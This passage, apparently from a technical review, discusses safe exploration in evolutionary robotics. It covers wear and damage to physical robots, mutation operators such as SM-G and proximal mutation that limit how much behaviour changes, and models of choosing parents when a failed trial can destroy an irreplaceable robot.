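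One way to correct outdated scores is to retest old parents. In the AIBO experiments, Hornby and colleagues retested a controller after it had served as a parent four times. They did this to correct scores that were high by luck, but it would also replace scores from when the robot was in better condition. Each retest uses up trials and adds some wear.

Sensor feedback might help too. The AIBO and QuadraTot gaits were open-loop, meaning the robot repeated a fixed pattern of movement whatever its sensors detected. So were the gaits that Zykov, Bongard and Lipson evolved on a pneumatic robot in *Evolving Dynamic Gaits on a Physical Robot* (2004). A controller with feedback can sometimes compensate when a motor weakens, which an open-loop controller can't do, so these experiments may exaggerate the effect of wear on controllers with feedback.

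Replacing a worn or broken robot with a spare does not restore the old scores either. The fastest earlier QuadraTot gait reached 17.8 centimetres per second on a copy of the robot in Oslo but averaged 12.95 on the copy at Cornell, a drop of 27 per cent. The floors and the coverings on the feet also differed, so differences between the robots may account for only part of the drop. A laboratory that switches to a spare robot should still retest the parents before comparing them with new offspring.

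### Why published results understate the risk

Researchers seldom report damage, as Lehman notes, and they design their experiments so that little can go wrong. Simulated arenas usually contain only walls and the objects needed for the task. When a controller moves to a real robot, the researchers often make the real arena just as bare, run the test once and supervise it closely.

MacIver (2011), who works outside evolutionary robotics, also writes in *Robots That Evolve Like Animals Are Tough and Smart—Like Animals* that research robots "break, all the time" and that people in the field prefer not to highlight it. His own robotic fish was again being repaired for broken fin rays. This is one researcher's account and gives no failure rate, but it fits poorly with the impression from published papers that robots rarely break.

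If researchers leave accidents out of their papers, the true accident rate in laboratories is higher than the published one. An experiment that wrecks its only robot in the first week may also never lead to a paper. If researchers remove everything fragile from the arena, even the true laboratory rate underestimates the rate in a home or an office.

Even if no damage went unreported, the published trials are too few to rule out a small risk of damage. If the robot with adjustable legs was undamaged in all 384 of its evolutionary trials, and the trials were independent, its risk of damage could still be as high as 0.8 per cent per trial at the 95 per cent confidence level. For the 3,000 controller tests in the six ERS-110 runs, the same calculation gives a limit of 0.1 per cent per test. Both limits apply only with the robots' protections in place, which were a speed cap in one case and a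 pen with an automatic stop near the walls in the other.

### Test tasks with hazards

Lehman's remedy is to add dangers to the standard tasks of evolutionary robotics, for example by putting deep holes or fragile, valuable objects in a maze. In simulation, researchers could then count the accidents during the whole search without losing any robots, as well as score the final controller. If two algorithms both solved the maze in 5,000 trials, one after 400 falls into holes and the other after 12, they would score the same on an ordinary maze test.

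Lehman proposed the maze with holes but did not build it. He also suggested a task in which the kinds of environment change as evolution proceeds, with algorithms compared by their number of catastrophic failures. Reinforcement learning researchers already had some tests of this sort, and he recommended that evolutionary researchers try them, including a safe-exploration task from a set of small grid worlds that Leike and co-workers published in 2017.

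Such a maze would cover only sudden accidents. The simulator would also need motors that heat up and weaken with use to test whether an algorithm protects them. The QuadraTot simulator lacked such motors, and Lee and colleagues found that many gaits that were fast in simulation did poorly on the real robot, largely because its servos were too weak and shut down.

The AIBO experiments included a mild physical hazard. Hornby and colleagues laid six plastic rods across the carpet in three of their six ERS-110 runs. Robots that took low steps caught a foot on a rod, fell and received a low score, and by the end of these runs the gaits had steps high enough to clear the rods. On all four surfaces tested, the best gait evolved with the rods was faster than the best gait evolved without them. The researchers wanted a robust gait and did not compare algorithms by their number of falls. But the result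 suggests that removing every hazard from training has a drawback, since robots on the bare carpet never had to take high steps.

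## Mutation operators that limit the change in behaviour

A robot that can tolerate few bad trials needs a mutation operator that produces few bad offspring but enough variation for evolution to make progress. In their 2018 paper on safe mutations, Lehman and colleagues limited how much a mutation changes the network's outputs, rather than its weights. They computed an estimate of this change before testing the offspring, using data that most evolutionary algorithms discard.

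### Comparing outputs on recorded inputs

While the parent runs its trial, the program records a sample of sensor readings, X₁ to X_I, and the motor commands that the network gave in response. Feeding the same readings to a mutated copy shows how far its commands would differ. The mean squared difference is the divergence:

Divergence(δ; w) = (1/I) Σᵢ Σₖ (NN(Xᵢ; w)ₖ − NN(Xᵢ; w + δ)ₖ)²

Here w is the parent's list of weights, δ is the mutation, and NN(Xᵢ; w)ₖ is motor command k for reading i. A divergence of zero means the copy would respond to every recorded reading exactly as its parent did.

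Computing the divergence takes no robot time. The approach assumes that a trial takes much longer than a pass through the network. This is especially true on physical robots, since a small network can process thousands of stored readings in well under a second.

The simpler of the two methods is safe mutation through rescaling, or SM-R. It picks a random direction in weight space, then searches for the step length that gives a target divergence, which the researcher sets in place of a mutation rate. Each step length tried requires one forward pass over the stored readings. SM-R needs no gradients, so it also works for controllers that are not differentiable. But it can only scale the mutation as a whole, so a few very sensitive weights may still account for nearly all of the change.

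### Dividing by sensitivity

Safe mutation through gradients, or SM-G, adjusts each weight's change separately, according to its sensitivity. The gradient ∇NN(Xᵢ; w)ₖ lists the slope of motor command k with respect to each weight at reading i. SM-G combines the sizes of these slopes over all readings and commands into one sensitivity per weight, then divides each weight's change by it:

s = √( Σₖ ( (1/I) Σᵢ |∇NN(Xᵢ; w)ₖ| )² )

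δ_adjusted = δ / s

SM-G uses gradients of the network's outputs, whereas ordinary deep learning uses gradients of error or reward. Its gradients therefore don't indicate which mutations would improve fitness. SM-G only evens out how much mutating each weight changes the outputs.

Suppose a network has a single output, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the one recorded input is (10, 0.1), and the raw mutation adds 0.05 to both weights. The output moves by 0.505, nearly all of it through w₁. The sensitivities are 10 and 0.1, so SM-G turns the mutation into (0.005, 0.5), and each weight moves the output by 0.05. SM-R can also bring the total change down to 0.1, which is a divergence of 0.01, but only by shrinking both changes about fivefold:

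| Mutation | Change in w₁ | Change in w₂ | Output change through w₁ | Output change through w₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| SM-R | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.00099 |
| SM-G | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With SM-R, w₂ changes about fifty times less than with SM-G, so evolution would hardly explore it.

Unlike SM-R, SM-G does not cap the total change, which still grows roughly with the square root of the number of weights. A mutation strength that suits a small network may therefore be too high for a large one. A researcher could divide by sensitivity and then rescale the result, but Lehman and colleagues tested the two methods separately.

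### Three ways to compute the sensitivity

The formula for s above, with its absolute values, defines the variant SM-G-ABS. It requires a lot of computation because the usual software libraries can efficiently compute the gradient of a sum, but not a sum of absolute gradients, so every recorded reading needs a separate forward and backward pass.

SM-G-SUM drops the absolute values, so the program can process all the readings together:

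s_SUM = √( Σₖ ( Σᵢ ∇NN(Xᵢ; w)ₖ )² )

The drawback is that slopes of opposite sign cancel, which Lehman and colleagues call washout. If the example had a second recorded input of (−10, 0.1), the slopes for w₁ would be 10 and −10. Their sum is zero, so the most sensitive weight would appear to have no effect, and dividing by its sensitivity would give it an enormous mutation. SM-G-SUM also leaves out the division by I, which Lehman and colleagues found worked better, possibly because it offsets some of the washout.

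The second-order variant, SM-G-SO, starts from the divergence itself. The gradient of the divergence is zero at δ = 0, where parent and copy are identical, so this variant uses the curvature along the proposed mutation instead:

s_SO = √|Hδ|

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence. With a million weights, H would have a trillion entries, but computing the product Hδ takes only one additional backward pass.

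In the two-weight example, s_SO is about (3.2, 0.32), a ratio of ten to one instead of a hundred to one, so w₁ would still move the output ten times as much as w₂ after the correction. The correction is only partial here because both weights feed the same output on a single reading. If they fed separate outputs, equal raw changes would have equal effects after the correction.

### Tests on parity and mazes

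Lehman and colleagues compared these operators with plain Gaussian noise on every weight, using a simple evolutionary algorithm without crossover. They tuned the mutation strength separately for each operator on nearly every task, so that a badly chosen setting would not put plain noise at a disadvantage.

| Task | Weights | Runs per method | Result compared with plain noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent parity | about 1,300 | 20 | All SM-G variants were faster; SM-R was faster only if failed runs count |
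| Maze, 16 hidden layers | 1,266 | 20 | SM-G-SO was faster; only SM-G-ABS solved every run; SM-G-SUM was no different; SM-R did worse |
| Maze, 32, 64 and 101 layers | about 200,000 to 1 million | 20 | SM-G-SUM solved more runs; it also beat SM-G-SO |
| Image maze seen from above | 25,805 | 20 | SM-G-SUM and SM-G-SO solved it consistently and in fewer trials |
| Image maze seen in first person | 20,573 | 30 | SM-G-SUM and SM-G-SO solved more runs |

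In the parity task, a recurrent network receives four bits one at a time and has to report whether the number of ones is odd. Plain noise failed in three of its 20 runs of up to 100,000 trials each. The researchers then applied 50 new mutations from each operator to every solution evolved with plain noise, SM-G-SUM or SM-G-SO, and measured the average share of performance that survived. SM-G mutations preserved significantly more performance than plain noise did, whichever operator had produced the solution (p < 0.001).

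The protection therefore comes from the operator and does not depend on evolution first finding a robust parent. However, the researchers tuned each operator for fast evolution and did not match them on how much they changed the outputs, so some of the difference may come from smaller steps.

The results were more mixed in a maze task, where a simulated wheeled robot with distance sensors and a compass pointing to the goal was scored on how close it ended to the goal, measured along the shortest route. Its 16-layer network was deliberately much deeper than the task required, so that mutations would easily disrupt its behaviour. SM-G-ABS was ahead of plain noise after 60,000 trials (p < 0.05), but its lead was no longer significant at the end of the runs. SM-G-SUM did no better than plain noise, which Lehman and colleagues suspect was due to washout.

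But SM-G-SUM performed best on the largest networks, where washout should also have been possible. These networks had 32 or 64 layers of 125 units, or 101 layers of 48 units, and success fell with depth for every operator tested. They also had shortcut connections that skip layers, so the reversal may not be due to size. Lehman and colleagues say it is unclear which features of a task determine which variant works best.

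In the image mazes, the network received a 64 × 64 greyscale picture. In the version seen from above, the picture covered only the squares around the robot and many junctions looked the same, so the network needed memory to find its way. The researchers left SM-R and the computationally intensive SM-G-ABS out of these tests.

### How a small measured change can still do harm

None of these experiments used a physical robot or counted damage, so although they are evidence that SM-G produces fewer degraded offspring, they don't show whether it produces fewer damaging ones. Lehman later wrote that methods for keeping policy changes small, though not originally meant for safe exploration, might be adapted to it, on the assumption that larger changes are more likely to be degenerate. This assumption seems reasonable on average, but it can fail badly for a particular robot.

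SM-G can fail because it uses inputs recorded in the parent's trial, and the offspring may reach situations that the parent never met. Suppose the wheeled robot's parent met no wall on its right during its trial, and its right sensor averaged 0.01 from stray noise. The weight a₃, which makes the robot turn away from walls on that side, would have a sensitivity of 0.01. SM-G divides by sensitivity, so it would turn a raw mutation of 0.008 into 0.8. That is enough to take a₃ from −0.8 to 0, and the offspring would hit the first wall on its right. Without the division, the mutation of 0.008 would have done no harm. SM-G makes the largest changes to the weights that the parent hardly used, which may include weights that matter only in an emergency.

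A small change in output can also tip a robot over in a familiar situation. In the pole model of a two-legged robot, the controller pushes back with k times the lean, so the sensitivity of k is the average size of the lean. If the parent stays within about half a degree of upright, that average is at most 0.0087 radians. At 0.0087, SM-G scales a raw mutation of −0.02 to −2.3, which takes k from 12 to 9.7, just below the 9.8 needed to stand. Yet the command changes by only about 0.02 on the recorded inputs. SM-G changes k more when the parent balances better, because k then appears less sensitive.

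Keeping offspring close to their parent in behaviour also preserves the parent's faults. Most offspring of the fast walker with the overheating motor would overheat the motor too. Because each generation is compared only with the one before, a lineage can also drift far from its safe seed in small steps.

### Proximal mutation

Bodnar, Day and Lió (2019), in *Proximal Distilled Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, broadened the sample of recorded inputs. They started from Khadka and Tumer's 2018 method, in which a population of networks evolves alongside a reinforcement learner. The learner trains on the population's experience, and the method regularly copies the learner into the population. The 2018 method mutated a fraction of the weights with Gaussian noise.

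The replacement, called proximal mutation, is SM-G-SUM with a different source of data. Each network keeps a "genetic memory" of its latest 8,000 steps of experience, and a mutated copy inherits all of it. The sensitivity calculation uses 256 states drawn from this memory, and some of them may be states that only an ancestor visited. If the wheeled robot's grandparent had met a wall on the right, the calculation might show that a₃ matters. The memory still contains nothing about situations that neither the network nor its ancestors have met, and newer experience eventually replaces the old.

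Bodnar and colleagues tested the operators on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. They picked ten parents at random and mutated each with both operators. Most copies with Gaussian noise had a fitness close to zero or below, while proximal copies often did better than their parents. In one case they examined closely, the proximal copy scored 5,496 and the Gaussian copy −187. They also compared the states each copy visited with those its parent visited, using the KL divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.03 for the proximal copy and 0.53 for the Gaussian copy. In a further example, the difference grew smoothly as they raised the mutation strength, so they could use that setting to control how much behaviour changed.

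Better offspring did not always lead to a better final result. With proximal mutation as the only change, the mean final score over five runs rose from 2,049 to 3,497 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, and from 10,963 to 13,668 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. On Ant, the mean rose only slightly, from 4,330 to 4,528, and the median fell from 5,164 to 3,331.

Performance on Ant improved clearly, to a mean of 6,845, only when Bodnar and colleagues also replaced crossover, the mixing of two parents' genomes. Ordinary crossover regularly produced offspring with less than 40 per cent of the better parent's fitness, because units in the same position in two networks may do different jobs. Their version trains the offspring to imitate, in each remembered state, whichever parent's action the learner rates higher. Careful mutation cannot repair a network that crossover has already broken, so an algorithm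 that uses crossover needs to limit the damage from that step too.

### Mutations informed by violations

Proximal mutation treats all remembered states alike, whether the robot was driving freely or about to crash. Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli (2022), in *Exploring Safer Behaviors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, computed the sensitivity only on states where the robot had violated a safety requirement. Their method, Safety-Oriented Search, interrupts a reinforcement learner at intervals and looks for a safer version of its current network:

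1. During training, the program stores every unsafe state the robot visits, as marked by a cost signal separate from the reward.
2. At each interval, it makes several copies of the network and mutates them. It divides each weight's noise by the average size of the output slopes on a batch of the stored unsafe states. Sensitivities below a set threshold are raised to that threshold.
3. Each copy runs a series of trials. Those with at least the original's reward and at most its cost go through to the final choice.
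4. Among these and the original, the program picks the network that breaks the fewest written safety rules, and training continues from there.

SM-G can make very large changes to weights that look unimportant, and the threshold in the second step limits these changes. Marchesini and colleagues report that the threshold improved performance.

The formula keeps the change in behaviour near unsafe states moderate and spreads it over the weights, but the noise is as likely to steer the robot towards a hazard as away from it. They describe the mutation as a bias towards different, safer actions in those states, but it is the later steps that select safer copies. The formula also doesn't limit the change in ordinary states, where a different set of weights may be sensitive, although in a plotted example the mutated network chose actions much like the original's.

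The written rules cover basic navigation, such as turning or backing up when a hazard is too close in front. Proving how often a network breaks them was too slow during training, so the researchers estimated the rate from samples. Sampling was more than 70 times faster and, with suitable settings, its estimates differed from the formal result by less than 0.5 per cent.

The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots have to reach goals without touching hazards. Over ten runs per task, Safety-Oriented Search earned about as much reward as PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method with no safety constraint, with a much lower safety cost. Its final cost was close to that of the best constrained method, but this is weaker evidence than its reward, because the researchers had set the constrained methods' cost limit to the level that their own method reached. Its reward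 was much higher than that of the constrained method that best respected the limit.

On one navigation task, Marchesini and colleagues replaced their mutation with output-gradient mutation computed on arbitrary states, which is essentially SM-G. This gave lower reward and more violations than PPO without evolutionary search. Gaussian noise also did worse than PPO. Both results are odd, because the search should replace the network only with a copy that did at least as well. Perhaps some copies were lucky in their trials. On this task, limiting the change in behaviour reduced violations only when the sensitivity was computed on unsafe states.

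*Safety-Informed Mutations for Evolutionary Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini and Amato, 2022) uses the mutation without the written rules. It builds on the framework in *Genetic Soft Updates for Policy Evolution in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marchesini, Corsi and Farinelli, 2021), which periodically tests mutated copies of a learner and uses the results to adjust the learner's weights. On a simulated four-legged robot with 12 joints, the 2022 method earned about as much reward as two constrained methods at a significantly lower cost. A third constrained method stayed within its cost limit but never learned to walk. In a simulated indoor navigation task, where each collision added to the cost, PPO had a higher reward and a higher cost than the 2022 method.

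These costs describe the controllers at the end of training, so they do not show how many collisions happened during training, which is what matters for safe exploration. The mutation also needs recorded violations before it can work, and on hardware each violation could be an accident. If no violations were allowed, the store of unsafe states would stay empty. Marchesini and colleagues acknowledge that their search assumes access to a simulator.

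Gavra and van Kampen (2024), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, applied a safety-informed combination of evolution and reinforcement learning to a simulated fixed-wing aircraft. It held the commanded attitude better than a leading reinforcement learning method in nine of ten cases, which included faults and changed flight conditions. It also produced smoother control signals, which would probably be easier on real actuators. The comparison measured how well the aircraft flew, not how many unsafe trials the search needed.

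### Bounds that hold beyond the recorded inputs

Some work from 2026 avoids the dependence on what the parent happened to experience. Farinati, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *NEVO-GSPT*, leave the parent network intact and add the output of a small random network R to its own:

offspring(x) = parent(x) + m·R(x), with −1 ≤ R(x) ≤ 1

The last unit of R always outputs a value from −1 to 1, so the offspring's output differs from its parent's by at most m on every possible input, including inputs that no ancestor has met. With m = 0.05 on each wheel, the wheeled robot would keep its reaction to walls on the right, because the parent's wheels run at −0.2 and 0.8 beside such a wall and the offspring's would stay within 0.05 of those speeds. The pole would also stay up, because with k = 12 and enough damping, an added push of at most 0.05 shifts its resting position by at most about 1.3 degrees.

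The bound applies to each mutation separately, so 20 mutations in a row could change a wheel's speed by up to 1, which is the difference between standing still and full speed. A companion operator removes earlier additions, mainly to stop the network from growing. Farinati and colleagues tested the method only on four data sets where the task is to predict a number, so its value for robots is still a conjecture.

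A fixed region around the safe seed would also prevent drift. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) computes such a region for reinforcement learning. It starts with a safe network and a list of all the states in which at least one action is unsafe. It then looks for the largest box around the network's weights inside which every network provably prefers a safe action in all the listed states. The box has a separate width for each weight. After each training step, the method moves any weight that has left the box back to its edge.

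The proof requires the network to give a state's n safe actions more than n/(n + 1) of the total probability. At least one safe action then has more than 1/(n + 1), while the unsafe actions together have less than that, so the most probable action is safe. The program covers the whole box by calculating, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit can take as the weights vary. These ranges become looser with depth, so the box is smaller for deep networks.

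In one experiment, a network that could cross a small simulated frozen lake without falling into a hole then learned to cross a second lake with holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, it crossed the first lake safely only 10 per cent of the time. The figure was 60 per cent with a common method that discourages changes to important weights, and 100 per cent with SafeAdapt. With all three methods, the network learned to cross the second lake every time.

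Anisimov and colleagues did not try evolution, but their proof covers every network in the box, regardless of how it was found, so clipping mutated genomes to the box would give the same guarantee. This approach might suit evolution better than it suits a learner that explores with random actions, because the guarantee holds only when the network always takes its most probable action, which an evolved controller can do throughout its trial.

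However, the guarantee covers only the original task, so a robot learning the second lake could still fall into its holes. The method also needs a finite set of states and actions, and every action that could lead to an unsafe state at the next step must be labelled in advance. A walking robot moves through a continuous range of positions, and it may start to fall several steps before any single action would be labelled unsafe. Once it is toppling, it may have no safe action left, but the method requires at least one in every state in the set.

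## Choosing parents when a failed trial can destroy the robot

Even a careful mutation operator produces some offspring that damage the robot, and how many depends partly on which parents the algorithm copies. If one bad trial can destroy a robot, the choice of parents also affects how many robots remain for later trials.

Allmendinger and Knowles, in *Evolutionary Search in Lethal Environments* (2011), give the example of a robotic capsule that a patient swallows so that doctors can examine or treat the body from inside. The capsules have to prove reliable in live animals before anyone uses them on people. A laboratory has a fixed number of prototypes and sends them new control software by radio. Some of that software causes a malfunction that ruins the capsule. The laboratory cannot replace it, so every later generation can test one fewer controller. The same could happen with drones, robot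 swarms or any other machines that people can reprogram remotely and destroy by accident.

### A population that can only shrink

In Allmendinger and Knowles's computer model, a controller is a string of 50 bits, and a formula gives its fitness. Testing a string whose fitness is below a fixed threshold is lethal and permanently removes one member of the population. A string that scores poorly but above the threshold may not be selected, but its robot can still test another string.

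The first population was the best 30 of 1,000 random strings, to imitate a laboratory that starts with good controllers. The threshold was the fitness of the 250th best string, so about three quarters of random strings would destroy a robot. Each run lasted up to 200 generations, or 6,000 trials if every robot survived. Each setting had 100 runs, each on a different fitness landscape, and all the algorithms had the same landscapes and starting strings.

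The fleet has 30 robots, so the safety budget is 30 unsafe trials, but each one also slows down the rest of the search. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2021), in *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques*, note that these algorithms cannot predict whether a string is safe before its trial. The algorithms can only keep a lethal string out of the population afterwards.

Allmendinger and Knowles used artificial problems instead of robots because hardware experiments cost too much to repeat often enough for reliable statistics. In 2022, Kim and colleagues knew of no evolutionary research on safe optimisation since 2011, so the results had probably not been tested on hardware by then.

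### Landscapes and algorithms

The test problems are NKα landscapes, which Hebbron, Bullock and Cliff introduced in *NKα* (2008). N is the number of bits in a string. Each bit's contribution to fitness depends on its own value and the values of K other bits. When K is 0, a search can set each bit separately and climb steadily to a single peak. When K is 10, flipping one bit changes its own contribution and, on average, those of ten others. Strings that differ by one bit can then have very different fitness, and the landscape has many peaks.

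In the original NK model, every bit has the same influence on average. Raising α gives a few bits much more influence than the rest, like the few highly sensitive weights in a neural network. Mutating one of these bits can ruin a good string.

Allmendinger and Knowles compared three ways of choosing parents:

- **Independent hill-climbers:** each robot has its own string and tests a mutated copy of it. It keeps the copy if it is at least as fit. The robots never share strings.
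- **Tournament selection:** for each parent, the algorithm draws four members of the population at random and copies the fittest. The next population consists of the best strings among the parents and the surviving offspring.
- **Breeding only from the best:** every offspring is a mutated copy of the fittest string in the population.

The table gives the average fitness of the best string found when each mutation flipped exactly one bit and the algorithms did not use crossover. Both landscapes had α = 2.

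| Landscape | Method | Without lethal trials | With lethal trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less rugged (K = 4) | Hill-climbers | 0.733 | 0.712 |
| Less rugged (K = 4) | Tournament of four | 0.727 | 0.722 |
| Less rugged (K = 4) | Best only | 0.723 | 0.718 |
| Rugged (K = 10) | Hill-climbers | 0.743 | 0.665 |
| Rugged (K = 10) | Tournament of four | 0.728 | 0.707 |
| Rugged (K = 10) | Best only | 0.721 | 0.710 |

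On the rugged landscape, the hill-climbers went from the best of the three methods to the worst. They scored 0.665, barely above the 0.652 that 6,000 random strings achieved when no trial was lethal. Breeding only from the best lost 0.01. On the less rugged landscape, the choice of parents mattered much less.

A more traditional genetic algorithm also did badly. It used tournaments of two and flipped each bit independently with probability 1 in 50. On the landscapes with large K and α, its population died out after about 25 generations on average. If the risk had been constant, that would mean a loss of roughly 15 per cent per trial.

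Flipping each bit independently is risky because the number of flips varies. The average is one flip per copy, but among copies that differ from their parent, about 42 per cent have two or more flips, which puts them further from a string known to be safe. With exactly one flip per copy, the algorithm makes such jumps only when it runs out of untested neighbours.

### Why diversity becomes a liability

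When a failed trial does no damage, a diverse population helps because it searches several fitness peaks at once and is less likely to get stuck on a poor one. Allmendinger and Knowles argue that diversity becomes a disadvantage when trials can be lethal, because a diverse population is more likely to produce offspring far from any string that has survived.

This is why crossover does harm. It can combine halves of two strings that each work only as a whole. With tournaments of four on the rugged landscape, using crossover for half of the matings lowered the score from 0.707 to 0.694. On the less rugged landscape, it made almost no difference.

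This explanation fits the hill-climbers less well, because their offspring also differ from their parents by a single bit. Their margin above the threshold probably matters more. Suppose the threshold is 0.55, three robots have strings with fitness 0.58, 0.64 and 0.70, and a mutation lowers each string's fitness by 0.05. The first robot is destroyed and the other two survive. If all three had tested mutated copies of the 0.70 string, with the same loss of fitness, none would have been destroyed. Selection moves the whole fleet to fitter strings, whereas an independent hill-climber on a low fitness peak stays near the threshold and keeps risking its robot.

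In the model, when a hill-climber's robot dies, the algorithm discards the parent string along with the lethal copy, even though a computer could easily have kept the parent. Under tournament selection, the parent stays available to the remaining robots. Some of the gap between the methods may therefore come from losing parent strings rather than from diversity.

Diversity can still help where the variables act independently. In one of their 2022 tests, Kim and colleagues used a landscape with two variables and four peaks, and placed half of the safe seeds on one peak and half on another. A plain evolutionary algorithm found the highest peak, where it had no seeds, but made unsafe trials on the way. Crossover probably helped, because each group of seeds had one of the two variables right. In another test, the same algorithm made more unsafe trials with a population of ten than with a population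 of two.

Breeding from the best protects robots in the lethal model only because the lethal strings have low fitness by definition. The fast walker that overheats its motor has high fitness, so the same rule would push the whole fleet towards overheating. The model also has no noise. On a real robot the top score may be partly luck, and breeding from a single lucky controller would base every robot's next controller on it.

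### How fast a fleet disappears

Even a small risk per trial wears down a fleet that nobody can replenish. If each robot runs one trial per generation and has a probability q of being destroyed each time, the expected number left after g generations is

survivors = starting number × (1 − q)^g

If each of 30 robots has a 1 per cent risk of being destroyed in each generation, the expected number left after 200 generations is 30 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 4. Half are expected to be lost within 69 generations. At a risk of 0.1 per cent, about 25 would survive all 200 generations. At 2 per cent, the chance that none survive is about 59 per cent.

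The losses also use up the planned trials, since a dead robot tests nothing. The next table divides 6,000 planned trials among fleets of different sizes, with a 1 per cent risk per trial:

| Robots at the start | Generations | Trials completed | Robots lost | Robots left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 200 | about 2,600 | 26 | 4 |
| 60 | 100 | about 3,800 | 38 | 22 |
| 200 | 30 | about 5,200 | 52 | 148 |

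Each robot in the large fleet faces only 30 trials, so most survive them all. Allmendinger and Knowles found a similar pattern when they held the planned number of trials at 6,000 and varied the population size. With lethal trials, a large population evolving for a few generations did better than a small one evolving for many. Without lethal trials, about 30 hill-climbers gave the best result on the rugged landscape. They advise spending money on building more robots at the start rather than on a longer testing phase.

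This advice improves the final controller but does not make the search safer. In the example, the fleet of 200 completes twice as many trials as the fleet of 30 and loses twice as many robots. The advice would be poor if each lost capsule also injured the animal carrying it, a harm the model does not include.

A larger fleet also needs stronger selection to make progress in so few generations. Allmendinger and Knowles recommend larger tournaments when a search that can destroy robots starts with more than 30 of them. Beyond a certain fleet size, adding robots no longer helps a search that breeds only from the best.

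They also experimented with an algorithm that learned in advance when to change its own settings. One policy that worked well added randomness only near the end of a run, and only if a reasonable number of robots remained. It probably worked because losing a robot late sacrifices fewer trials. A robot lost in the first of 200 generations misses up to 199 later trials, while one lost ten generations from the end misses at most ten. But this assumes that robots are useful only for the trials left in the run. A laboratory that wanted to use its capsules afterwards would have no reason to take more risks at the end.

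### Why some losses are unavoidable in this model

Allmendinger and Knowles write that "no innovation at all will be possible" if the search may test only designs known to be safe. They assume that any untested design could be lethal, so a search allowed no losses could only rerun the safe designs it started with. They conclude that some rate of loss is desirable and must be balanced against the shrinking fleet.

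The conclusion follows from the assumption, but many robots don't need such a strong assumption. For instance, SafeAdapt's box of provably safe weights contains countless networks that have never run. Allmendinger and Knowles themselves suggest screening offspring before upload, assuming that similar designs have similar fitness.

### Robustness that evolves without design

Choosing parents by fitness can also favour mutational robustness, even if nobody selects for it. If two parents are equally fit, but most mutated copies of one fail and most mutated copies of the other work, the robust parent will have more descendants (Bullock, *Will selection for mutational robustness significantly retard evolutionary innovation on neutral networks?*, 2003).

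At high mutation rates, this advantage can outweigh a difference in fitness. Caltech describes work by Wilke, Ofria, Lenski and others in which slow replicators on a broad, low fitness peak beat fast replicators on a high, narrow one. The researchers called this "survival of the flattest".

As an illustration, suppose type A makes 10 copies per hour and type B makes 7. A mutation leaves a copy of A working 20 per cent of the time and a copy of B working 90 per cent of the time. If each copy mutates with probability u, and copies that fail leave no descendants, the working copies per hour are

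A: 10 × (1 − 0.8u)

B: 7 × (1 − 0.1u)

Without mutation, A wins 10 to 7, but B wins when u is above about 0.41. This resembles the way an evolution strategy favors wide peaks, but it comes from competition between lineages rather than from averaging over noisy copies.

A population of irreplaceable robots may gain little robustness in this way. Under tournament selection in the lethal model, a parent with many lethal offspring stays in the population as long as its own fitness is high, and the whole fleet bears the losses. Each hill-climber bears its own losses, so robust lineages should last longer, but this selection works by destroying robots.

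### Whether robustness slows improvement

A population that avoids the edges of a safe region may also miss improvements just beyond them. Bullock tested this by comparing a standard genetic algorithm with a "plateau crawler". The crawler differs only in that it replaces each failed mutant with a copy of its parent, so a fragile parent loses no descendants. He counted how many new strings each algorithm found outside the region of equally fit strings where it started.

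His simplest problem used strings of 100 bits. Every string with more than 50 ones had full fitness, and all the others had zero fitness. Over 500 runs of 100 generations, the crawler found more new strings outside the region than the genetic algorithm, which had drifted away from the boundary because parents near it had more failed offspring.

The result did not hold on a more realistic problem, in which fitness depends on how an RNA molecule folds. There the genetic algorithm did slightly better on average over 100 starting sequences. The crawler stayed longer at fragile strings and kept producing the same mutants. The genetic algorithm also did better on random landscapes, unless robust strings were clustered, in which case the crawler usually did better. Bullock concluded that selection for robustness need not be a serious obstacle to innovation, but Allmendinger and Knowles cite him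 only for the cases in which it is.

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) describe how populations that are robust to mutation can still evolve new traits. A neutral mutation leaves an organism's traits unchanged but can greatly alter which traits the next mutation could produce. A robot's genome could likewise accumulate mutations that don't affect how well the robot drives, until one more mutation could improve its driving.

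For a robot, a string outside the starting region might be a better controller or one that wrecks the machine, and Bullock's measure counts both as discoveries. When the genetic algorithm avoids the boundary in his simplest problem, it finds fewer new strings, but on a physical robot it would also cause fewer accidents.

### When survivors refill the population

Lethal mutations can speed up evolution. *Evolutionary adaptation is facilitated by the presence of lethal genotypes* (Blavatska and Waclaw, 2023) models up to about 1,000 organisms that compete for resources and evolve towards the fittest genotype. Each replication has a 4 per cent chance of producing a viable mutant. When a further 75 per cent of replications produced lethal mutants, the population shrank to about a fifth of its maximum, but on random fitness landscapes with eight-bit genotypes it reached the fittest genotype about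 a thousand times sooner.

In such landscapes, a lineage often has to pass through several less fit forms (a fitness valley) to reach the best genotype. Without lethal mutations, fitter organisms quickly outcompete these forms. Lethal mutations reduce every type's number of viable offspring by the same factor, which also shrinks the differences in that number between types.

In Blavatska and Waclaw's equations, if the organisms in the valley replicate 30 per cent more slowly than the starting type, their disadvantage in growth rate is 0.3 × 0.96, or about 0.29, without lethal mutations and 0.3 × 0.21, or about 0.06, with them. Lethal mutations therefore let these organisms last longer and have more chances to mutate again. By the third step into the valley, there are about 20 times as many organisms with lethal mutations as without, although the total population is much smaller.

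The benefit of lethal mutations depends on the fitness landscape having valleys. They slowed adaptation on a flat landscape or with genotypes of only three bits. The benefit also depends on the survivors being able to keep replicating. A lethal mutant dies at birth, its parent lives on, and new births keep the population steady.

Small populations may even benefit from lethal mutations. MSUToday (2017) reports work by Adami and colleagues on organisms that have always lived in small groups. Their genomes evolve so that mutations either have no effect or kill the individual. This gives the rest of the population a chance to survive, because slightly harmful mutations can otherwise build up until the population dies out.

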